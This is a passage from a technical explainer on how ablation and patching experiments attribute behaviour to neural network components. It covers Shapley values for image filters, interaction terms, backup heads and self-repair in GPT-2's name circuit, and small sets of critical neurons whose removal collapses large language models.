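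$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac12$$

No other way of dividing the total performance among the filters satisfies all three of these conditions: a filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable filters get the same value, and if the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each filter's value is the sum of its values under those two measures.

The result is a fair share of the total, but it doesn't reveal how the filters work together.

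| Two filters that | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back each other up | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Are both required | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Contribute independently | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

### Estimating the values in a large network

Calculating exact Shapley values for n elements requires measuring the performance of all 2ⁿ subsets, as *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) notes. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values in three steps.

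1. They drew random orders of the filters, removed the filters one by one in each order, and recorded how much performance fell each time. The average fall for a filter is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.
2. They stopped following an order once accuracy dropped below a threshold, and counted the remaining contributions as zero. Removing about 10 percent of the filters at random is enough to ruin Inception-v3, so this skips most of the work.
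3. They used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a method for deciding which uncertain option to sample next. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter and samples only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value. It stops when the top 100 are clearly separated from the rest.

In a smaller network, the bandit step used 8.7 percent as many samples as plain sampling, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988. The computation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

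The network's fragility makes the second step efficient, but it also makes the method worse at valuing filters that have backups. Suppose, to simplify, that the network works normally until 10 percent of its filters are removed and then fails completely. Removing a filter without a backup has an effect only when that filter is among the first 10 percent removed, which happens in 10 percent of orders. If two filters back each other up, removing them has an effect only when both are among the first 10 percent, which happens in 1 percent of orders, and they split the credit. Each gets a twentieth of the value of a filter that has the same effect alone, rather than half, so filters with backups can still rank low in a large network.

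### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Most of the values were close to zero, and a few were large. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent. Removing 20 reduced it to 8 percent, and removing 30 reduced it to the level of random guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Choosing filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, required removing about twice as many for a similar effect.

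More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones, and the early ones responded to simple properties such as light and dark or vertical stripes. These early filters may matter because so much of the network depends on their output, not because they identify any class. Chance-level accuracy fits a general breakdown of the network, unlike the below-chance accuracy that the worst adversarial triple caused in ResNet-20.

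When Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on one class instead, they found filters that mattered to that class but not to overall accuracy, mostly in deeper layers. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values for the class "carousel" left 20 percent accuracy on carousels, compared with 64 percent after removing the top ten by neuron conductance. For the four classes they show, removing the top filters by Shapley value also did more damage than removing the top filters ranked by the effect of removing each alone. One of the top filters for "dumbbell" responded to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them.

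They then looked for filters with negative values in SqueezeNet, which they had trained to classify gender from celebrities' faces. They used accuracy on a dataset balanced by gender and skin colour as the performance measure. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 percent, with only a small loss on the original celebrity photographs. They computed the values on half of the balanced dataset and tested on the other half, so the improvement doesn't come from selecting filters on the test images. The result shows that these filters lowered the network's accuracy on these faces, but not which features they detect.

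To find the filters behind adversarial vulnerability, Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with images altered to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Their performance measure was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, so a filter has a high value if it helps the attack or lowers that accuracy. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74 to 67 percent.

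This test comes close to the one missing from Coppola and Lee's experiment, because it neutralises a few channels during an adversarial run and checks whether the attack still works. However, it replaces each channel's value with an average rather than with its value on the clean image. It also used attacks designed for the intact network, which might fail after many kinds of change to that network. The success rate of attacks made with other networks fell by 37 percent on average. This is better evidence that the 16 filters are a real weak point, because those attacks are not tuned to this network's weights. Removing the filters is not a defence, since a new attack designed for the altered network succeeds again.

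The filters' values for the attack and for clean accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3. Bau and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the channels attacks change most are those that matter to the original and target classes. The two results are compatible because a channel can be vital for recognizing ski resorts or bedrooms but hardly affect accuracy over all classes.

### Marginal contributions and total effects

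Coppola and Lee score a channel by the average total effect of swapping the sets that contain it, whereas the Shapley value averages only the effect that the channel adds to a set. Suppose that a layer has three channels, A, B and C, and that swapping a set has an effect of 1 if it includes A and 0 otherwise. Of the two pairs that contain C, swapping A and C has an effect of 1 and swapping B and C has an effect of 0, so C gets an average of one half although it does nothing. Its Shapley value is 0 because adding C to a set never changes the effect.

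Total effects also count the same damage more than once. Suppose A and B are the only channels and either can compensate for the other. Swapping one does no damage, so each scores 0 when swapped alone. When both are swapped, each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the actual damage. The averages can still rank channels correctly, but they can't be read as each channel's share of the damage.

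The logits from Coppola and Lee's runs on their two 16-channel layers would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the margin, without sampling or a bandit algorithm. The same logits could also be used to average a channel's marginal contributions separately for each number of channels already swapped, which would be more informative. If two channels back each other up, each one's contribution rises from 0 to 1 once the other has been swapped. If the network depends on both, the contribution falls from 1 to 0, and if they are independent, it stays at one half.

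## Why single effects do not predict joint effects

Trained language models also contain components that back each other up. The best-studied case is how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes sentences with the right person's name. These components are attention heads rather than channels, but the same arithmetic applies to any components that an experimenter can overwrite separately.

### Attention heads and the name task

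For each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, averages information from them using these weights, and adds the result to the token's vector. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

If a prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In a 2023 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Nine heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Four S-Inhibition heads use this signal to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and three Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers lower the margin. The other eight are backup Name Movers, which the researchers found only by removing the main three.

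### What corrupting one component measures

Corrupting a component in a clean run can give a different answer from restoring it in a corrupted run, as the AND and OR gates of Heimersheim and Nanda showed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two measurements differ. Let *Y*(*m*, *r*) be the margin when the component is in state *m* and everything that reaches later layers without passing through it is in state *r*, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Then

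$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{corrupting}}\;=\;\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{restoring}}\;+\;I$$

$$I=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)$$

Restoring the component measures what it contributes by itself, because nothing else in that run carries information from the clean input. Corrupting it measures the same contribution plus *I*, its interaction with everything left unchanged.

Suppose the margin is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the component in the clean run lowers the margin to 1, an effect of 2. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the margin to −0.5, an effect of 0.5. The difference, *I*, is 1.5, so three quarters of the component's effect in the clean run depends on the state of the rest of the network.

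The differences in GPT-2 are even larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the altered prompt had new names and no name occurred twice. Head 9.9 below is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Effect of restoring | Effect of corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
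| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.6 ranks second of 144 heads by the effect of restoring it and 142nd by the effect of corrupting it. Its clean output contains the right name, so adding that output to a corrupted run helps a lot. When the head is corrupted in a clean run, other heads make up for its loss, and the margin rises. Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It only steers other heads towards the right name, and the altered prompt doesn't contain that name, so restoring the head has no effect.

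Neither corrupting components nor restoring them is a safe way to rank them. Corrupting moves four backup heads that behave like Name Movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Restoring ranks all nine heads that detect the repeated name between 19 and 139, although corrupting places them all in the top 26.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a bound on the interaction:

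$$|I|\;\le\;\lVert\delta_M\rVert\;\lVert\delta_R\rVert\;\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the clean and the altered input, δ_R is the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ gives the margin as a function of the vector they both contribute to. The last factor is the largest curvature of Ψ, or how fast its slope changes, between the four runs. If the slope is constant, the component's effect is the same whatever the rest of the network contributes, and the interaction is zero.

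As a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(*z*) = *z*², which has a curvature of 2 everywhere, and let *z* be 0 in the corrupted run. If the component adds 1 and the rest adds 2, the interaction is 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4, the product of the two changes and the curvature (1 × 2 × 2). Halving the component's change halves the interaction to 2.

The proof requires a smooth function, which a transformer usually is but a ReLU is not. Suppose a later unit of an image network outputs max(0, *x* − 1), and swapping either of two channels raises *x* from 0 to 0.8. Each swap alone leaves the output at 0, but swapping both raises *x* to 1.6 and the output to 0.6. With a ReLU, the interaction can be exactly zero for small changes and appear only when the changes are large enough to switch a unit on.

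The similarity of the two prompts has the effect the bound predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small twice, once by corrupting them and once by restoring them, and compared the rankings.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Names | The two names swap | 0.919 |
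| Later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17…") | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Names | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |

A gender bias task fell in between, at 0.603. In larger models the agreement can almost disappear. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with new names and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year task.

Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction, partly because it leaves some of the mechanism unperturbed. When the two names are swapped, one of them still occurs twice, so the heads that detect repetition produce similar outputs on both prompts. Head 5.5 ranks second by the effect of corrupting it when the names are new, but drops out of the top 26 when they are swapped.

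An adversarial image is very close to the original, which keeps the changes in the first layer small and favours additive effects. But closeness in pixels doesn't guarantee that effects will add, because the attack selects changes that have a large effect on later layers.

### From single effects to joint effects

Let *E*(*S*) be the fall in the margin when an experimenter overwrites all the components in a set *S*. For any network and any set, this joint effect splits exactly into

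$$E(S)=\sum_{i}E(i)+\sum_{i<j}I_{ij}+\sum_{i<j<k}I_{ijk}+\cdots$$

where the sums run over the members of *S*. The pair and triple terms are

$$I_{ij}=E(ij)-E(i)-E(j)$$

$$I_{ijk}=E(ijk)-E(ij)-E(ik)-E(jk)+E(i)+E(j)+E(k)$$

Each term is what remains of a set's joint effect after subtracting the terms for all its smaller subsets. A set of three channels has three single effects, three pair terms and one triple term. A set of 16 has 65,535 terms, all of which can be computed from Coppola and Lee's logits for each of their two 16-channel layers. Testing pairs is not always enough, because if a network works as long as any one of three channels is intact, every single effect and pair term is zero and the whole loss of performance appears in the triple term.

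A positive pair term means that each component matters more when the other is gone, as with backups. The same relationship makes *I* negative in the four-run formula, because that formula takes the component's effect when everything else is clean and subtracts its effect when everything else is corrupted.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both positive and negative pair terms among the early MLP blocks that GPT-2 small uses for the year task. Ablating one block lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the single effects by 0.216, probably because the two blocks' functions overlap. Pairs that included the first MLP block had negative terms, between −0.286 and −0.391, because later blocks use its output and contribute less once it is ablated.

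Researchers use conflicting labels for a joint effect that is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that ablating a group of heads and a group of neurons together in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, had about 24 percent less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and calls this redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the same label for pairs of features in a biology model whose joint effect was typically 0.74 of the sum. But components that back each other up produce a joint effect larger than the sum, and a shortfall fits components that depend on each other at least as well as it fits redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes the pairing of S-Inhibition heads with one kind of repetition detector in GPT-2 as its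 strongest synergy, and in the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues the joint effects of such pairs also fall short of the sum.

Interactions between large groups of components can make removing more of them do less harm. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their outputs on the altered prompt lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and replacing the smaller set did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on the circuit. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the margin by 1.44, so they normally help. Replacing them after the circuit heads have been replaced raises the margin by 1.08, so in that state they push the output towards the wrong name. No ranking of single heads could predict this, because the same heads have opposite effects in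 the two states.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of the Name Mover heads and their backups to zero, separately and together. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects are close to additive within each group but not across the groups. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 when the Name Movers are intact and by 1.02 when they have been removed. The effects of removing a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive, so the excess is specific to these heads. With all 11 heads removed, the model still kept half its margin and answered 71 percent of prompts correctly.

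The three Name Movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. After the removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response to the removal therefore offsets part of the loss.

The backup heads account for only part of the compensation. The direct contribution of the remaining 133 heads also rose, from −0.77 to 0.39, slightly more than the increase from the backups. Some of this rise probably comes from Negative Name Movers no longer lowering the margin. In the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, corrupting head 10.7 normally raises the margin by 1.25, but lowers it by 0.27 once the Name Movers are gone. Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had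 about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working.

Researchers call such compensation self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits Rushing and Nanda with tracing it partly to LayerNorm, the step that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. For example, a vector with components 3 and 4 has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the 4 into 0.8. If the 3 is removed, rescaling turns the 4 into 1, which is a quarter larger, even though the head that produced it has not changed. In the name circuit, rescaling explains only a small part of the growth in the backups' effects, because about 80 percent of that growth remained when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

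*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also disputes the idea that the network reacts to damage. It argues that heads already oppose each other in the clean model, so removing one head also removes what the others were counteracting. The joint effect is the same size under either explanation, but only the damage explanation requires a mechanism that is inactive until the network is damaged.

### Why a silent backup looks useless

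Gong and colleagues proved that tests on the intact model can fail completely to identify a backup. Let *q* be 1 if the main component works and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* and *n* be the activations of two other components, both equal to 1. The margin is

$$M=q+(1-q)\,b$$

While *q* is 1, the margin is 1 whatever the values of *b* and *n*, so setting either to zero has no effect and the gradient with respect to each is zero. Any score based on a component's activation, gradient or single ablation in the intact model must therefore be equal for the two. Once *q* is 0, setting *b* to zero lowers the margin from 1 to 0, while setting *n* to zero still has no effect.

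One solution is to ablate each component twice, once with the main components present and once without them, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This growth equals the sum of every interaction term linking the component to the removed set, so pairs and triples don't have to be tested individually. In GPT-2 small, where the main components were the Name Mover heads, testing the 141 other heads took 283 runs over the prompts. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Backups do leave some traces in the intact model, since ranking heads there by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the Name Movers reached 93 percent. However, removing the heads selected this way was a poorer match for removing the documented backups. The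 top eight heads ranked by growth included four of the eight documented backups.

The method requires the experimenter to already know the main components. When Gong and colleagues instead removed triples of other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, worse than chance.

### Combinations that single interventions never produce

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain the same limitation through the internal states that an experiment produces. Suppose component B normally computes *b* = 2*a* from component A's value *a*. In the clean run, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. Setting *a* to 3 lets B recompute, which gives the state (3, 6). Setting *b* to 5 leaves *a* at 1, which gives (1, 5). Whatever values are chosen, patching A gives a state on the line *b* = 2*a*, and patching B gives one on the line *a* =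 1.

Now compare two candidate accounts of the output:

$$Y_1=a+b\qquad\qquad Y_2=a+b+(a-1)(b-2a)$$

The extra product is zero on both lines, so the two accounts agree on every intervention that changes only *a* or only *b*. Only a joint intervention can distinguish them. For example, setting *a* to 3 and *b* to 5 together gives 8 under the first account and 6 under the second.

Two channels in the same layer are a simpler case because neither feeds into the other. The term that single swaps miss is then the product (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀), where *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the clean values. With more components, more such terms are possible. Among polynomials of degree three or less, single interventions leave 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined for two components and 40 of 56 for five.

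These exact results assume that B is a straight-line function of A. If A instead acts on B through a softmax, patching A alone can reveal any such polynomial term, because the states it produces no longer lie on a simple curve. In real models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patching gave only weak evidence of the interaction. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the relevant interaction term was more than ten times as large, in mean square, under joint patching as under single patching.

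Because an experiment that could miss an interaction does not show that one exists, Kadu and colleagues tested for interactions by running all four combinations for pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one Name Mover, setting both outputs directly. In a typical run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.6 percent of its usual size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17 percent. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions.

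This is compatible with the large interaction of head 8.6, because S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing which name the Name Mover copies, and fixing the Name Mover's output blocks that effect. Most of the interaction therefore seems to come from one head altering another, and little from how later layers combine their outputs. Channels in a single layer cannot alter each other, so swapping them cannot produce the first kind of interaction. However, the first-layer channels of an image network have many more nonlinear layers after them than these late heads do.

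### Neurons whose effects nearly add

Interactions between MLP neurons can also be small. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons that affect whether a chat model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. In each of four models, they ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 most important neurons. They measured interaction as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects, divided by the joint effect.

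| Model | Pairs in the same layer | Pairs in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |

A value of 0.02 means that adding the single effects predicts the joint effect to within 2 percent. The values for Qwen3-4B cover only pairs in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect. In the other two models, single neurons had effects below the noise level, so the test was uninformative.

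The effects of ablating neurons in the same layer must add exactly only if everything after that layer is linear. Liu and colleagues argue that they must add exactly because ablating one neuron leaves the activations of its neighbours unchanged, but their own figure of 0.064 shows a small departure from exact addition, even though many of the same-layer pairs in Llama were in its last layer.

They also added up the pair interactions for each prompt, in two models, and compared the total with the gap between the joint effect and the single effects. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, which they interpret as a sign that the interactions are noise rather than a consistent correction. The low correlations could also reflect untested interactions. The expansion is exact, so any part of the gap that the tested pairs don't explain must come from untested pairs or larger groups.

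The choice of neurons matters too, because all of them scored highly in the intact model and a backup that is inactive there would not. The name circuit would also have looked nearly additive if someone had tested only its three Name Movers together.

### When ranking channels one at a time is safe

A simple argument gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that for every set of *k* channels, the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects by at most ε. Let *T* be the *k* channels with the largest single effects and let *B* be the set with the largest joint effect. Then

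$$E(T)\;\ge\;\sum_{i\in T}E(i)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\sum_{i\in B}E(i)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;E(B)-2\varepsilon$$

Ranking channels by their single effects therefore finds a set whose joint effect is within 2ε of the best set's. If the best triple lowers the margin by 5 and ε is 0.2, the top three channels together lower it by at least 4.6. For the 11 name heads, ε would have to be at least 0.63, which is nearly the sum of their single effects, so the guarantee would be useless.

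Ranking heads individually can work nearly as well as testing them together, even without such a guarantee. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how Pythia-410M changes its preferred answer when one symbol becomes more common in the prompt. They selected sets of attention heads either by ranking heads individually or by adding one head at a time and testing the whole set. They scored each set, out of 2, on how much of the change it removed when ablated and how much it reproduced when patched. Across four versions of the task, the sets chosen by individual ranking scored 1.29 to 1.87, and those chosen by testing the whole set scored 1.41 to 1.88. Testing the whole set improved the score by about 1 to 11 percent.

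If swapping one channel lowers the margin by 3, that channel can do that much damage in an otherwise clean run, however the channels interact. It is riskier to conclude from a ranking that a channel with a small effect doesn't matter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that a null ablation result is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant.

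Three checks that take little compute can reveal whether a ranking is misleading. An experimenter can rank the channels once by corrupting each one and once by restoring each one. A large disagreement between the two rankings means that interactions are affecting the order. She can also overwrite the top channels together and compare the fall in the margin with the sum of their single effects. Finally, she can repeat the ranking with the top channels already overwritten, which would expose backups among the rest. If a group is small enough to test every subset, she doesn't need a ranking. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons.

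No standard threshold separates safe interactions from unsafe ones. In 39 ablation experiments on five trained networks, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* found that the size of the interaction reliably tracked the accuracy of the paper's simplified theory. But a cutoff that separated success from failure in the first 14 experiments did not hold in the other 25.

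## Small sets of neurons in language models

Overwriting a handful of neurons can change a language model's answer or stop it from producing sensible text. Those neurons might hold the fact or ability that the model has lost, or they might supply a constant value that later layers depend on regardless of the question. The most common check, overwriting random neurons for comparison, cannot distinguish between these two cases.

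### Zeroing neurons until the model breaks

Qin, Yu and colleagues (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, 2025) searched 21 language models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins the model. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

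The search has two stages:

1. Run the model on a passage of 30 tokens and record the activation *A* of every neuron. Repeat this *K* = 100 times, each time adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the token vectors at the input. Rank the neurons by how far they move on average:

$$\text{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|A_s^{\text{clean}}-A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\big|$$

2. Set the top neuron to zero and measure perplexity, then the top two, the top three and so on. Stop when perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

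The ranking resembles the neuron sensitivity of Zhang and colleagues but uses random noise instead of an attack, and it has the same bias towards neurons with large values. The second stage tests only one set of each size, so a neuron that ranks high but has no effect stays in the final set.

These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
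|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.86 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The number of neurons needed to make a model collapse does not scale with model size, and some models are harder to collapse than others. In Qwen2.5-32B, the search went through 1,000 neurons without raising perplexity a hundredfold.

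Some of these perplexities are too high to come from missing information alone. Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama models have perplexities in the millions, which means that they confidently predict wrong tokens. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B answered five simple questions, including "What is 2 + 2?", with only strings of slashes. The breakdown is general rather than limited to a particular skill, since three damaged models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, from coding to graduate-level science.

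For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three neurons with 16 passages in five languages. The noise may explain part of this consistency. Token vectors in models like Llama usually contain numbers far below 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 probably obscures the text and makes the noisy runs look much alike for any passage. But the dependence is not limited to one model version, since zeroing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B also ruined two earlier Llama models of the same size.

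### Three neurons and "Paris"

Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse by asking DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. With one critical neuron set to zero, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74. With two it was 0.46, and with all three it fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely.

The jump also appears in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so it is not just an exaggeration caused by using probabilities. Zeroing the second neuron lowered the log-odds of "Paris" by 1.2, and zeroing the third lowered them by 12. The third neuron might matter more than the others, or the model might still produce "Paris" as long as any one of the three works.

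To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in two smaller models. Llama-3.2-1B gave these results:

| Critical neurons zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.59 million |

The four neurons compensate for one another. Zeroing all of them raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 11.4 per token, while the increases from zeroing each one alone add up to only 0.09. About 10.6 of the 11.4 comes from the interaction of all four, which no test of three or fewer neurons could detect.

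In the measurements, the critical neurons appear to act like an OR gate, in which one working neuron is enough. Qin and colleagues instead describe them as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron's function depends on the others, but then removing one neuron should do most of the damage, as with an AND gate. The measurements also confirm that no neuron in these two sets is superfluous. Nobody has checked this for the other 19 models, and the 45 neurons of Qwen2.5-32B may well include some that contribute nothing.

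### Are these units simply very large?

The MLP blocks of these models have three weight matrices instead of two:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x),\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A neuron in the usual sense is one entry of *a*. Qin and colleagues report that most critical neurons belong to the "down_proj" component, which is *W*_down, mainly in the first and last layers. They do not specify whether they zeroed entries of *a*, which go into this matrix, or entries of the output, which come out of it.

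A critical neuron is probably one coordinate of the vector that an MLP block adds to a token's vector, rather than an entry of *a*. Setting an entry of *W*_up *x* or *W*_gate *x* to zero also sets the matching entry of *a* to zero. Yet in Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked entries from these earlier matrices raised perplexity only to 307. If the critical neurons were entries of *a*, this would probably have removed them, although the rankings need not pick out the same entries. The total number of neurons also suggests an unusual definition. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million, but the paper reports over 1.1 billion.

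A few coordinates of a token's vector can be far larger than the rest. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described these massive activations as persisting at fixed positions across layers. Setting one to zero could do great damage through normalisation, the rescaling of each token's vector that also contributes to self-repair. Suppose a vector's components are 100, 3 and 4. Its length is about 100, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the 3 and the 4 into 0.03 and 0.04. If the 100 becomes 0, the length drops to 5 and the 3 and the 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, twenty times what later layers normally receive. If the 100 becomes −100, the length doesn't change, so they stay at 0.03 and 0.04.

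This account predicts that reversing the sign of a critical neuron does much less harm than zeroing it, and Qin and colleagues found exactly that. They multiplied the critical neurons by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
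| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of each value changes it by twice as much as zeroing does. If later layers use the values as ordinary evidence, reversal should do more damage than zeroing. The results suggest that these models mostly depend on the values being large, whatever their sign.

The same account can explain a sudden collapse without assuming that neurons work together. For example, a vector might have four coordinates of 100, while its other coordinates have a combined length of 5. Removing one, two or three of the large coordinates makes the remaining coordinates 1.2, 1.4 or 2 times as large after rescaling, and removing all four makes them 40 times as large.

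Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not scale outliers, but their checks mostly test for other things. They repeated the experiment with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical perplexities. This rules out rounding errors and overflow but not scale outliers, because a value a thousand times larger than its neighbours is just as large in 64 bits. They also report that a normalisation measure did not change at all in any layer after the collapse. That is hard to reconcile with such different outputs, unless they measured something that is constant by design, such as the length of a vector after rescaling.

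Removing normalisation from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B. This is evidence against explanations that depend on one particular layer, but the other 15 layers still had normalisation, and removing it may damage a model even when its neurons are intact.

Their comparison of rankings is better evidence that critical neurons are not just the ones with the largest activations. In three models of about 70 billion weights, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did much less damage than zeroing the few critical neurons. The ranking might still have missed critical neurons with large activations if it averaged over tokens, because a neuron with an enormous value on one token can have an ordinary average, or if it placed large negative values last.

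Critical neurons may also be related to super weights, single weights in *W*_down whose removal can severely damage a model, which Yu and colleagues reported before this work. Coordinate *i* of an MLP block's output is

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,a_j$$

If a weight of 2 multiplies a neuron with the value 50, it adds 100 to coordinate *i*. An experimenter can remove that 100 by deleting the weight, zeroing the neuron or zeroing the coordinate. A super weight, a massive activation and a critical neuron could therefore be three parts of one mechanism. Qin and colleagues consider their finding fundamentally different, partly because removing weights only reduces accuracy, although they also call the impact of removing them catastrophic. Checking whether the critical coordinates coincide with those of the super weights and massive activations would do much to settle whether all three belong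 to one mechanism.

### The Lion King demonstration

Other researchers look for small groups of neurons that matter to one answer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models are understandable without first breaking activations down into other features. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one treats weak activations.

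In one Goodfire demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph, a map of how much components contribute to one another and to the answer, to find 18 "Lion King" neurons. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

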